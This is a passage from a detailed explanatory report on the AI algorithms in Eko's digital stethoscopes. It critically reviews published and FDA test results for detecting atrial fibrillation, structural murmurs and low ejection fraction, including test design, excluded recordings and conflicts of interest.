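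The clearance summary from the FDA (2025) describes 1,256 recordings from 314 people (median age 67.5) at two American sites, all made with the CORE 500, Eko's newer stethoscope. Several experts read each trace, and 23.5% of the good-quality traces showed atrial fibrillation. The lower half of the table applies the results to a hypothetical 1,000 general practice patients, 20 of whom are in atrial fibrillation during the recording.

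| | 2020 software | EFAST |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 73.1% (66.2 to 80.0) | 94.7% (91.5 to 97.8) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 97.7% (96.5 to 98.9) | 94.1% (92.1 to 96.1) |
| Correctly flagged, of 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Wrongly flagged, of 980 | 23 | 58 |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 25% |

EFAST misses far fewer cases, but in this example it produces two and a half times as many false alarms. That seems worthwhile if doctors check every alarm with a standard ECG, but not if some prescribe anticoagulants without one.

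More surprisingly, the older software's sensitivity fell from 100% to 73.1%. The most likely explanation is that Eko changed how it counted unclassified traces. If the 2020 software had left about a quarter of all traces unclassified, whatever their rhythm, and Eko had counted these as "not atrial fibrillation", the sensitivity would have fallen from 100% to 74.3%. The specificity would have risen from 96.2% to 97.2%, because a trace counted this way cannot be a false alarm. Both figures are within about a percentage point of the 2025 results. The FDA summary does not explicitly describe the counting method, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, the software had not become worse, and the first test had left out most of its failures.

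The change of device may also have contributed. The CORE 500 has three electrodes, according to *Transforming cardiology with AI*, while the DUO has two, and the 2020 clearance covered only recordings from the DUO and the original CORE. Eko warns in its manual that the software was trained on a limited number of ECG directions and will not be accurate with all of them. The older software may therefore have performed worse on unfamiliar traces, and might score above 73.1% on the DUO.

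The patients also differed. Atrial fibrillation was about twice as common in the 2025 recordings as among the classified recordings of 2020, if the estimate of 58 is right. That alone shouldn't change sensitivity, but a different mix of patients can include more cases that are hard to recognise. The 2025 test wasn't especially strict either, because Eko excluded 97 recordings on which the experts disagreed, and these were presumably among the hardest. But differences between patients cannot explain why EFAST found more cases, because both programs analysed the same recordings.

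Eko states on its help page that EFAST works only with its CORE models and only in the United States, and that the DUO stays on the older software. The British practices in TRICORDER therefore presumably used some version of the 2020 algorithm. Kelshiker and colleagues write in the trial's protocol that international validation studies have shown all three algorithms to perform well, but they cite only one study, which is about murmurs. The 2025 comparison is a better guide for atrial fibrillation, and it suggests that the software may miss about one case in four even when the abnormal rhythm is present during the recording.

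### What 15 seconds can miss

Sensitivity in these tests means the share of atrial fibrillation traces that the software flags, not the share of patients with atrial fibrillation whom a doctor would find. When the condition comes and goes, the software can correctly label a trace "normal" even though the patient has atrial fibrillation.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rhythm Monitoring Strategies in Screening for Atrial Fibrillation*, Diederichsen, Haugan and colleagues (2020) measured how large this gap can be. They analysed data from 590 people with risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation, whose implanted recorders had tracked every heartbeat for more than three years. They simulated shorter checks by sampling from the data. A single 10-second ECG would have found 1.5% of the people in whom the recorder detected atrial fibrillation. A 30-second ECG twice a day for two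 weeks would have found 8.3%, and 30 days of continuous monitoring would have found 34%.

The 1.5% figure is too low for the DUO's typical use. It includes everyone in whom the recorder found even one episode of six minutes or more in three years, and many of these people may not need treatment. Some patients in a GP's surgery have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation all the time, so any 15-second recording will capture it.

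For everyone else, a rough formula applies:

chance of a correct alarm = share of time in atrial fibrillation × sensitivity of the software

A patient who spends 5% of the time in atrial fibrillation has a 3.7% chance of a correct alarm with the 2020 software and a 4.7% chance with EFAST. Even perfect software would have only a 5% chance. Recording for 30 seconds instead of 15 would barely help, since episodes usually last much longer than 30 seconds.

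Spreading recordings over time catches more cases. With perfect software, ten recordings on widely separated days would give the same patient a 40% chance of detection (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Diederichsen and colleagues found that three separate 24-hour recordings caught more cases than one of 72 hours. But short checks must be repeated many times to make up for their brevity. In *Simulation of Daily Snapshot Rhythm Monitoring to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, one brief ECG a day found 10% of patients with abnormal atrial rhythms after two weeks and 50% after a year.

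Some researchers are trying to avoid the timing problem. *Single lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation* describes a network that uses a normal-looking trace and facts such as age and high blood pressure to estimate whether a patient has atrial fibrillation at other times. Eko's algorithm does not make this estimate. A patient with occasional palpitations and a normal DUO result still needs longer monitoring, ideally with a recorder that is running when the palpitations return.

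## How the software recognises valve disease from murmurs (2020 to 2026)

The DUO's murmur software detects valve disease indirectly, from the noise that a faulty valve may make, whereas an ECG can show atrial fibrillation itself. The software has no image of the valve, so people whose valve disease makes no murmur will usually get a normal result.

### How a faulty valve makes a sound

Blood that flows smoothly is almost silent. It becomes turbulent, and therefore noisy, when it has to pass quickly through a small opening:

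speed of the blood = flow ÷ area of the opening

A healthy aortic valve opens to about 3 or 4 cm², while severe stenosis narrows the opening to about 1 cm² or less. The ventricle then has to push blood through at least three times as fast to pump the same amount in the same time. This fast jet breaks up into eddies beyond the valve, causing vibrations that travel through the chest wall to the stethoscope. A leaking valve also produces a jet, but the blood flows backwards through a gap that should be closed.

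The timing of a murmur narrows down the possible faults, because each valve is open during one part of the heartbeat and shut during the other. A murmur while a valve should be open suggests that the valve is too narrow, while a murmur when it should be shut suggests a leak. The table shows the main faults on the left side of the heart, where the mitral valve separates the atrium from the ventricle.

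| Fault | What the blood does | When the murmur occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | Squeezes out of the ventricle | Systole, between the "lub" and the "dub" |
| Mitral regurgitation | Leaks back from the ventricle into the atrium | Systole |
| Aortic regurgitation | Leaks back into the ventricle | Diastole, between the "dub" and the next "lub" |
| Mitral stenosis | Squeezes from the atrium into the ventricle | Diastole |

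Doctors can't tell aortic stenosis from mitral regurgitation by timing alone, so they also consider where on the chest the murmur is loudest and how it changes during the beat. The murmur of aortic stenosis typically swells and fades, while that of mitral regurgitation is more even. Innocent murmurs, which are common in children, usually occur in systole too, but they tend to be soft and short.

The formula also helps explain why serious valve disease can be quiet. If a weak ventricle pushes half as much blood through the same narrow valve, the blood moves at half the speed and the murmur is softer, even though the valve is just as narrow. Moderate leaks are often faint too, and fat or lung tissue between the heart and the stethoscope muffles any sound.

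### The network behind the 2020 software

Eko's first murmur software, which the FDA cleared in 2020, reported only whether an adult had a murmur. *Deep Learning Algorithm for Automated Cardiac Murmur Detection* (Chorba, Shapiro and colleagues, 2021) describes the software's neural network in far more detail than Eko has published about the rhythm software.

The researchers drew a random sample from the first 60,000 recordings in Eko's cloud database, then selected from it to get enough murmurs. This left 5,878 recordings from 5,318 patients, more than 34 hours of sound. One physician sorted them into "heart murmur", "no heart murmur" and "inadequate signal", which included speech and lung sounds. The network thus learned to reproduce one doctor's judgement of sounds, without using heart scans in training.

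The software processes a new recording in four stages:

1. It filters out sound below 30 Hz and reduces the recording from 4,000 to 2,000 measurements a second. A 15-second recording becomes a list of 30,000 numbers.
2. The list passes through 34 layers of a convolutional network, the kind that slides filters along a signal. Shortcuts between layers add a layer's input to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train.
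3. The last layer produces three scores, one for each of the physician's categories, and the software converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. If the score for "inadequate signal" shows that the recording is too poor, the software gives no verdict. Otherwise it compares the murmur score with a fixed cut-off and reports "murmur" or "no murmur".

This network learned its own features from the raw heart sounds, so its developers did not have to assume which features identify a murmur. Many earlier programs relied on features that engineers had chosen.

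To test it, Chorba and colleagues enrolled 962 adults at four American hospitals and clinics. Staff recorded each patient at the four standard listening positions, first with the CORE and then with the DUO. Three cardiologists, each with at least ten years of practice, listened to 1,774 of the recordings through headphones and decided by majority vote whether each one contained a murmur.

The software rejected 226 of these recordings as inadequate. On the rest, its sensitivity was 76.3% and its specificity 91.4%. Many of the murmurs it missed were grade 1, the faintest on the six-grade scale that doctors use, and excluding these raised the sensitivity to 90.0%. The cardiologists also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement scored 0.478 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, so the experts were divided on some of the recordings counted as the software's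 errors.

Chorba and colleagues then compared the results with echocardiograms, which matter more to patients. They counted valve disease as significant if it was moderate-to-severe or worse.

| Valve disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Mitral regurgitation | 66.2% | 94.6% |

The software missed about one in fifteen patients with significant aortic stenosis but one in three with significant mitral regurgitation. A "no murmur" result is therefore much better evidence against aortic stenosis than against mitral regurgitation.

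Even the figure for aortic stenosis overstates the software's accuracy. The researchers removed 8 of the 81 patients with the disease because none of their relevant recordings was clear enough. The software flagged 68 of the other 73 (93%), which is 84% of the full group. The comparison group consisted of people with no structural heart disease and no more than trivial leaks, whereas a GP's patients also include many with mild disease, who are harder to classify.

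The valve results also provide little evidence about the DUO specifically, because the researchers used CORE recordings where they had a choice. Sensitivity for murmurs was slightly lower with the DUO than with the CORE. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for signal quality, which suggests that the DUO's recordings were noisier, and that would still be a disadvantage in a consulting room.

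*A Deep Learning Algorithm for Automated Cardiac Murmur Detection* (Chorba, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft of the paper, acknowledges that heart sounds contain more information than the presence of a murmur. In aortic stenosis, for example, a soft second heart sound and a murmur that peaks late both point to severe disease. A cardiologist can use these signs, but the network was built only to detect whether a murmur is present.

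The FDA summary of the 2020 software, which Innolitics reproduces, gives a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 87.8% for murmurs. The sensitivity is 11 percentage points higher than in the paper by Chorba and colleagues, although they describe their algorithm as the one the FDA cleared. The summary does not explain how Eko treated very faint murmurs, and leaving out some of them could account for much of the gap.

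The 2020 software gave the same result for a healthy person with an innocent murmur as for someone with severe aortic stenosis. Even a correctly detected murmur could therefore lead to an unnecessary scan.

### How the 2022 software separates innocent from structural murmurs

Eko's next version, the Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS), tries to make this distinction, in children as well as adults. The FDA summary in Innolitics' *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)* (2022) divides it into four algorithms:

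1. **Signal quality:** The first algorithm classifies the recording as good or poor.
2. **Heart sound timing:** The second locates the first and second heart sounds, which mark out systole and diastole.
3. **Murmur classification:** The third chooses between "no murmur", "innocent murmur" and "structural murmur".
4. **Murmur timing:** If there is a murmur, the fourth reports whether it occurs in systole or diastole.

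When the software reports a "structural murmur" in systole, the cause could be aortic stenosis, mitral regurgitation or another defect, such as a hole between the ventricles. The software does not identify which valve is affected, so an echocardiogram is needed to tell these conditions apart.

Eko tested the timing algorithm on 299 recordings that cardiologists had marked by hand. It found 96.2% of the first heart sounds and 92.3% of the second. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* (McDonald, Gales and Agarwal, 2024) explains that programs of this kind often perform poorly when a strong murmur or background noise masks the heart sounds. Misplacing a heart sound could make a systolic murmur look diastolic. The summary has no accuracy figure for murmur timing itself, which is a reason for doctors to treat that part of the result with caution.

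Eko's classification test used 2,380 recordings from 615 people aged 0 to 95, none of whom had contributed to the training data. About a third of the recordings came from the DUO and the rest from the CORE. Several cardiologists judged each recording without seeing the patient's echocardiogram, and Eko then combined their judgements with the echocardiogram.

EMAS detected structural murmurs with a sensitivity of 85.6% (95% confidence interval 82.6% to 88.7%) and a specificity of 84.4% (81.3% to 87.5%). These figures are slightly lower than those of the 2020 software, but that software only had to detect murmurs, while EMAS also had to distinguish those caused by heart disease.

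It is less clear how well EMAS performs its main new function, recognising innocent murmurs, because the test counted people with innocent murmurs and people with no murmur as one group. Specificity was 84.4% for the whole group but could be much lower for innocent murmurs, since hearts with no murmur are presumably easier to classify.

*Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Murmurs Associated With Structural Heart Disease*, a 2023 paper on the same software, reports that Eko trained it on more than 15,000 recordings. The software detected clearly audible murmurs in adults with 97.9% sensitivity and 90.6% specificity. On part of the test collection, it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with an average of 77.9% for ten clinicians. Most of its difficulty was therefore with faint sounds and with children.

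All of these results depend on what Eko counted as a structural murmur. Eko gave a recording this label only if an expert panel could hear a murmur and the echocardiogram confirmed structural heart disease, which could be mild (Mathew, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation models for cardiovascular disease detection via biosignals from digital stethoscopes*).

If no one on the panel can hear a patient's severe leak, the recording is labelled under this rule as having no structural murmur, and a negative result from the software counts as correct. The 85.6% is therefore the share of *audible* structural murmurs that the software finds. Its sensitivity for valve disease must be lower, and how much lower depends on how many cases produce no audible murmur.

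### The 2025 successor

EFAST, the successor that Eko tested for atrial fibrillation, also detects murmurs. It no longer has a separate category for innocent murmurs and reports only whether a structural murmur is present.

Mathew and colleagues, engineers at Eko, describe a transformer for heart sounds that may be related to EFAST, although they do not name it. They convert each recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness shown as brightness. In the first stage of training, a program hides 70% of the picture and the network has to fill in the missing parts. This requires no labels, so Eko could use many recordings from ordinary medical practice. The network then needed only 37,863 labelled recordings to learn to recognise structural murmurs.

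This network reached a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 95.4% on the collection that Eko had used to test EMAS. The improvement looks large, but Mathew and colleagues made the test easier by using the same collection to choose the best version of the network and set its cut-off. They got similar results on a second collection, from primary care clinics, but set a new cut-off for that one too.

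The official test of EFAST showed no such improvement. The FDA summary gives a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 86.0%, based on 2,460 recordings from 615 people. EMAS had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 84.5% on the same test set. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that EFAST is better at detecting murmurs.

Eko also left out 259 of the 2,460 recordings (10.5%) because the cardiologists could not agree on them. As in the atrial fibrillation test, leaving recordings out probably made the software look more accurate than it is.

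The results differed considerably by age:

| Age | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 85.9% | 76.0% |
| 18 and over | 81.7% | 93.9% |
| 60 and over | 82.2% | 90.9% |

The low specificity in children is probably due to their many innocent murmurs. For adults, false alarms are less of a problem than the overall figure suggests, but the software still misses almost one in five audible structural murmurs. None of the recordings came from the DUO, so the figures are only a rough guide to that device's performance.

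EFAST also sorts its alarms into "high likelihood" and "moderate likelihood". According to the FDA summary, 83.9% of the high-likelihood alarms and 48.8% of the moderate ones would be correct if a quarter of patients aged 60 or over had structural heart disease. A quarter is a high proportion for a GP's surgery. If 5% had the disease and the software performed equally well, the figures would fall to about 45% and 13%.

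### The 2026 comparison with ordinary stethoscopes

Rancier, Israel and colleagues tested the technology in American primary care (*Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, European Heart Journal - Digital Health, February 2026). The 357 patients were aged 50 or over and had risk factors for heart disease. Each had one examination with an ordinary stethoscope and another with the AI stethoscope, so differences between groups of patients can't explain any difference in what the two stethoscopes detected.

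The AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for moderate to severe valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary stethoscope. Its specificity was lower, at 86.9% compared with 95.6%. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in a press release that the device "more than doubles sensitivity".

Only 13 patients had the target disease, however. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people.

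| | Ordinary stethoscope | AI stethoscope |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of 13 with the disease | 6 | 12 |
| False alarms, of 344 without it | 15 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 6 ÷ 21 = 29% | 12 ÷ 57 = 21% |

The doubling reflects a difference of six patients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 64% to nearly 100% for the AI stethoscope and from about 19% to 75% for the ordinary one. The AI stethoscope probably finds more valve disease, but the study can't reliably show how much more.

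The press release calls the loss of specificity "minor", although false alarms tripled. For each additional case it detected, the AI stethoscope raised five additional false alarms. This may be worthwhile, since an echocardiogram is harmless, untreated aortic stenosis can kill, and some of the "false" alarms may have revealed milder disease worth monitoring. The study's senior author, Rosalie McDonough, told Hardner (2026) that digital stethoscopes could spare some rural patients a four-month wait for an echocardiogram. But the AI stethoscope in this study would lead to more scans, because it flagged 57 people and the ordinary one flagged only 21.

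McDonough works for Eko, and Eko funded the study, according to The Hospitalist's report on its presentation at a conference. These ties are a good reason to want an independent study with more cases, though they don't invalidate the results.

This comparison may also leave out silent disease. An earlier version, *Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Digital Stethoscope Significantly Improves Point-of-Care Screening*, gives the sensitivities as 94.1% and 41.2% for "audible" valve disease, and the press release for the final version refers to detecting "heart sound patterns" that indicate the disease. The number of cases also seems low. The earlier version puts clinically significant valve disease at one in ten adults over 65, but fewer than one in 25 patients in the final study had the target disease, even though half were 70 or older. Excluding people with a known murmur or diagnosis could explain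 some of that shortfall, and leaving out silent disease could explain more. If the researchers did leave it out, 92.3% overstates the share of all valve disease that the device would find.

### Training on murmurs or on heart scans

A developer can avoid this problem by labelling each recording with the result of the patient's echocardiogram, instead of an expert's opinion on whether there is a murmur. The network can then learn any feature of the sound that is associated with valve disease, including features that people can't hear. Disagreements between listeners also no longer affect the labels.

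McDonald, Gales and colleagues tried this with 1,767 British patients in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* (2026). Several members of the Imperial team behind TRICORDER worked on the study, and some of the recordings were made with the DUO. The researchers first trained a network to detect murmurs in public recordings, then refined it using echocardiogram results. They built a separate network for each of the four listening positions and used the highest of the four probabilities as the patient's result.

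The researchers tested the software on 263 patients kept out of the training data. For significant valve disease, defined as any stenosis or at least moderate regurgitation, its sensitivity was 72% and its specificity 82%. Both figures are lower than those for EMAS, but they are more useful because the test counted a patient with a silent leak as a miss and the researchers did not discard poor recordings.

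The next table gives the sensitivity for each disease, with the number of patients in brackets. The last column comes from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the software on four fifths of the training patients and tested it on the rest. This is a useful check because the test group was small.

| Disease | Test group | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Severe aortic stenosis | 98% (41) | 98% (132) |
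| Moderate aortic stenosis | 89% (19) | 85% (72) |
| Severe mitral regurgitation | 94% (17) | 90% (58) |
| Moderate mitral regurgitation | 75% (36) | 50% (176) |
| Severe aortic regurgitation | 45% (11) | 67% (18) |
| Moderate aortic regurgitation | 58% (26) | 63% (131) |

The result for severe mitral regurgitation is the most encouraging, because software trained on murmurs often misses this disease. The 66.2% sensitivity reported by Chorba and colleagues is typical. McDonald and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which a commercial system detected 63.3% of cases that were at least moderate to severe, even after rejecting 21% of the recordings. *Algorithm for predicting valvular heart disease from heart sounds* reports a Norwegian study of people not selected for heart disease. A network trained on murmurs detected 98.7% of cases of at least moderate aortic stenosis but only 56.3%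 of cases of at least moderate mitral regurgitation.

These comparisons do not prove that training on scans is better. The studies used different thresholds for "significant" disease, and no one has run both kinds of software on the same patients. For mitral regurgitation, McDonald and colleagues also accepted more false alarms than Chorba and colleagues did (a specificity of 82% versus 94.6%), which by itself raises sensitivity. Moderate leaks remained difficult to detect, and no choice of training labels lets a network detect a sound that is absent from the recording. When moderate mitral regurgitation was a patient's only significant valve disease, cross-validation gave a sensitivity of just 41%.

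Fourteen British GPs who judged the same recordings through headphones did worse than the software. Their combined verdicts had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%. They might have done better examining the patients in person with their own stethoscopes.

McDonald and colleagues also found that detection depends heavily on where the doctor places the device. With specificity held at 82%, the software detected 68% of cases of significant aortic stenosis and 60% of cases of significant mitral regurgitation from recordings at the pulmonary position alone. Combining recordings from the aortic, mitral and tricuspid positions raised these figures to 93% and 80%, and adding the pulmonary position hardly changed them.

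Doctors who record only at the pulmonary position, the best one for the DUO's ECG, will probably miss some valve disease. Chorba and colleagues found that Eko's software detected murmurs about equally well at all four positions, but they compared it with experts who had listened to the same recordings. If a murmur doesn't reach the pulmonary position, the software can miss the disease and still match the experts, who couldn't hear the murmur either.

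## How the software recognises weak pumping from the ECG (2019 to 2026)

A doctor can check the DUO's other two results by looking at the trace or listening to the recording, but usually can't confirm or rule out weak pumping this way. According to Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, nobody had a reliable way to detect a low ejection fraction (weak pumping) from an ECG before neural networks.

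### The Mayo Clinic's network

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, developed the method using its large archive of patients who had had both a twelve-lead ECG and an echocardiogram. They labelled each ECG with the ejection fraction from the patient's echocardiogram, trained a convolutional network on 35,970 of these pairs, and published the results in Nature Medicine in 2019. Bachtiger and colleagues report that the network detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with 86.3% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity.

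Both figures depend on the cut-off for a positive result, so researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Mayo's network reached 0.93, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

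It did less well on Russian patients, with an AUROC of 0.82, a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 67.3%. But a randomised trial in Mayo's primary care practices suggests that the twelve-lead version is useful. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) describes the trial, which involved 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors who received the network's results diagnosed a low ejection fraction (here 50% or less) in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, or five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many echocardiograms they ordered.

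Software that reads twelve-lead ECGs remains the benchmark. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (2026), such software had an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6% among 13,960 American patients.

### What a weak ventricle may do to the trace

An ECG can reveal weak pumping only indirectly, often because the damage that weakens the heart also disturbs its electrical activity. A heart attack, for example, leaves scar tissue that neither contracts nor conducts impulses normally. In Bachtiger and colleagues' study, 40 of the 105 patients with a low ejection fraction had had a heart attack, compared with 62 of the other 945.

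Hughes and colleagues looked for the signs in about 41,000 twelve-lead ECGs from Stanford University's hospital. They found that five ordinary measurements went a long way towards identifying patients with an ejection fraction below 35%. The formula combines them into a number x and then into a probability:

x = −9.10 + 3.69T + 0.0203Q + 0.0197H − 0.476D + 0.00673C

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The table lists what each letter means and shows the formula applied to two invented patients. Lead aVR records the heart's electrical activity from the direction of the right shoulder, and V3 is a lead on the front of the chest.

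| Measurement | Why it may change in a weak heart | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: height of the T wave in aVR | The muscle recovers abnormally after each beat | −0.25 mV | +0.05 mV |
| Q: length of the QRS complex in V3 | The impulse spreads more slowly | 90 ms | 150 ms |
| H: heart rate per minute | The heart beats faster because each beat pumps less | 65 | 90 |
| D: deepest dip of the QRS complex in V3 | The impulse takes a different path | −1.0 mV | −2.0 mV |
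| C: time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate | Recovery takes longer | 410 ms | 470 ms |
| Probability of an ejection fraction below 35% | | 2% | 50% |

Together, patient B's measurements make a weak heart about twenty times as likely, though none of them proves it. The probabilities apply to hospital patients like Stanford's, about a tenth of whom had such a low ejection fraction.

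This formula had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for a neural network that Hughes and colleagues trained on the same patients. The network has 159,153 adjustable numbers and the formula has six, so most of the useful information seems to lie in features that cardiologists already measure. Among patients who also had an NT-proBNP blood test, the formula did slightly better than that test (0.79 against 0.77).

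The simple formula also generalised better to unfamiliar data. Among 34,280 mostly healthy British volunteers, its AUROC was 0.83, while the network's fell to about 0.73. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the British ECG machines processed the signal differently. That is a reason to test such a network on the DUO itself, because a pocket device with dry electrodes differs from a hospital machine far more than hospital machines differ from each other.

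Nobody has fully shown which features the Mayo network uses. Bachtiger and colleagues compared traces it had classified correctly with those it had classified incorrectly, and saw no obvious consistent pattern. Researchers can make a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a trace that most affect the score, but Sau and Ng caution that these maps are better at exposing mistakes than at explaining correct answers. They cite networks that seemed to detect covid-19 on chest X-rays, some of which relied on a marker identifying portable machines, which staff tend to use for sicker patients.

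### From twelve leads to one

The DUO records one lead, so Mayo and Eko had to adapt the network. Attia, Dugan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of low ejection fraction from a one-lead electrocardiogram*, explain how they did it:

1. The original network processed each lead separately in every layer except one, which combined them. The researchers removed that layer, so the input shrank from twelve rows of 5,000 measurements to one row.
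2. They retrained the network on the same Mayo patients but treated each lead as a separate example. That gave about 430,000 training traces, and the network could not depend on any particular angle.
3. They scaled every trace so that its largest peak or dip had a size of 1, because the height of a trace varies with the position of the stethoscope.
4. The software analyses each trace twice, once as recorded and once upside down, and averages the two scores. Holding the device the wrong way round therefore makes no difference.

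The third and fourth steps discard information. After scaling, the network cannot use the voltage of a T wave or a deep dip, which Hughes and colleagues' formula does use. It can still use the heart rate, the length of the QRS complex and the size and direction of the T wave relative to the QRS complex.

The software outputs a number between 0 and 1. A higher score means that a low ejection fraction is more likely, but a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance. If the scores were probabilities, at least 34% of the patients who scored 0.341 or more in the London study would have had a low ejection fraction, but only 24% did.

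Attia and colleagues tested the retrained network on 100 Mayo patients who were having echocardiograms. One person recorded each patient with the DUO at five positions, both sitting and lying down, and separate software picked the clearest recording. With a cut-off of 0.538, the network found 7 of the 8 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and wrongly flagged 18 of the other 92. The AUROC was 0.89. The test showed little more than feasibility, because with only eight cases, one more miss would have cut the sensitivity from 87.5% to 75%.

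An independent test was valuable because the people behind this work had a financial interest in it. Mayo Clinic licensed the network to Eko and is an investor in the company. Zachi Attia and Paul Friedman, who both worked on the study, are among the algorithm's inventors, and Mayo discloses that they may benefit from a licence to another company, Anumana.

### The London study of 2021

Bachtiger and colleagues ran that test between February and May 2021. They did not help develop the network or the stethoscope, and they never saw the network's code. They recruited 1,050 adults attending seven NHS hospitals and community centres in London for an echocardiogram. The patients' average age was 62, and 41% were not White, compared with at most 10% in the earlier studies of Mayo's algorithm.

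Fifteen clinicians, sonographers and medical students made the recordings. Each patient lay down while an operator held the DUO at the four standard listening positions, and the patient then held it in both hands. The operator had one attempt at each position. Almost all patients had their scan during the same visit. In total, 105 patients (10%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

The table compares the five positions. Bachtiger and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each position, requiring a sensitivity above 81%.

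| Position | Usable ECG | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic | 80.6% | 0.75 | 81.9% | 53.3% |
| Pulmonary | 93.2% | 0.85 | 84.8% | 69.5% |
| Tricuspid | 90.1% | 0.78 | 81.9% | 55.2% |
| Mitral | 92.2% | 0.78 | 81.4% | 58.4% |
| Handheld | 87.2% | 0.79 | 81.4% | 60.1% |

The pulmonary position was best on every measure. An ECG recorded at the aortic position, only a few centimetres away on the other side of the breastbone, would be unusable about three times as often. Among people without a low ejection fraction, 47% would get a false alarm there, compared with 31% at the pulmonary position.

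The next table shows what happens when the cut-off changes or when the software combines two recordings. It leaves out patients whose recordings were unusable.

| Method | Cut-off | Low ejection fraction found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary only, stricter | 0.443 | 71 of 99 (72%) | 119 of 880 (14%) | 37% |
| Pulmonary only, more sensitive | 0.341 | 84 of 99 (85%) | 268 of 880 (30%) | 24% |
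| Pulmonary and handheld, either one positive | 0.450 | 67 of 81 (83%) | 157 of 783 (20%) | 30% |
| Pulmonary and handheld, weighted combination | 0.497 | 34 of 37 (92%) | 61 of 309 (20%) | 36% |

Lowering the cut-off at the pulmonary position finds 13 more patients but adds 149 false alarms, or 11 or 12 for each extra patient found. That seems reasonable if a positive result leads to a blood test, but less so if it leads to an echocardiogram with a long waiting list.

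Recording at two positions gives a better balance between detecting weak hearts and raising false alarms. A positive result from either recording counts, so the software has two chances to detect a weak heart. This allows a stricter cut-off for each recording, which reduces false alarms overall. However, both recordings have to be clear, which was true of only 82% of patients.

The weighted combination of the two scores gave the best result, with an AUROC of 0.91. Bachtiger and colleagues used data from 518 patients to set the weight of each score, then tested the combination on the other 346. Only 37 of those 346 had a low ejection fraction, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 98%. The researchers call this model exploratory.

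The single-position results probably also overstate the software's performance somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same patients they tested it on. They also could not tell how many patients already had a heart failure diagnosis. Finding known cases is less useful than finding new ones, and may be easier if the known cases are more severe.

Bachtiger and colleagues stress that false alarms were most frequent among people whose ejection fraction was just above the limit. The network flagged 47 of 109 people (43%) with an ejection fraction of 41% to 50%, and 215 of 820 (26%) with a normal one. This is somewhat reassuring, because an ejection fraction of 41% to 50% may well need attention, but the normal group was so much larger that it still accounted for about four in five false alarms.

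### Adding heart sounds

The version that the FDA cleared in March 2024, the Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT), also analyses heart sounds. Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, describe three networks, which analyse the ECG, the heart sounds and both signals together. Each one estimates the probability of a low ejection fraction, and the software averages the three:

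score = (ECG network + sound network + combined network) ÷ 3

For example, if the three networks give 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.6. The software reports a low ejection fraction if the score reaches a fixed cut-off. Eko set this cut-off using patients who were not in the final test, which is a stricter procedure than the one used in London.

The ECG network was originally Mayo's. Guo and colleagues report that it was trained on 44,959 patients, which matches the 35,970 in Mayo's training set plus the 8,989 whose data Mayo used to check the network during development. Eko Health's *FDA Clears First AI to Aid Heart Failure Detection During Routine Check-Ups* (2024) cites more than 100,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, a larger figure that perhaps includes patients used only for testing. Eko then refined the ECG network and trained the other two networks on 18,999 DUO recordings from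 1,852 people in the United States and India. Only 201 of these people had a low ejection fraction, so the sound network was trained on far fewer people with weak hearts than the ECG network was.

Heart sounds alone are the weaker signal, but they help. Mathew and colleagues compared the inputs using a newer research model, not ELEFT itself, on 2,960 of the people in ELEFT's official test:

| Input | AUROC | Specificity at 75.3% sensitivity |
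|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | 0.778 | 68.2% |
| ECG | 0.804 | 70.0% |
| Both | 0.845 | 78.3% |

Adding sound to the ECG cut false alarms by more than a quarter without missing more patients. Mathew and colleagues attribute this to the timing between electrical and mechanical events, the measurement Landgraf stressed in 2017. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't prove it, because two signals with different errors usually work better together than either alone, even if their relative timing carries no information.

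### The official test of ELEFT

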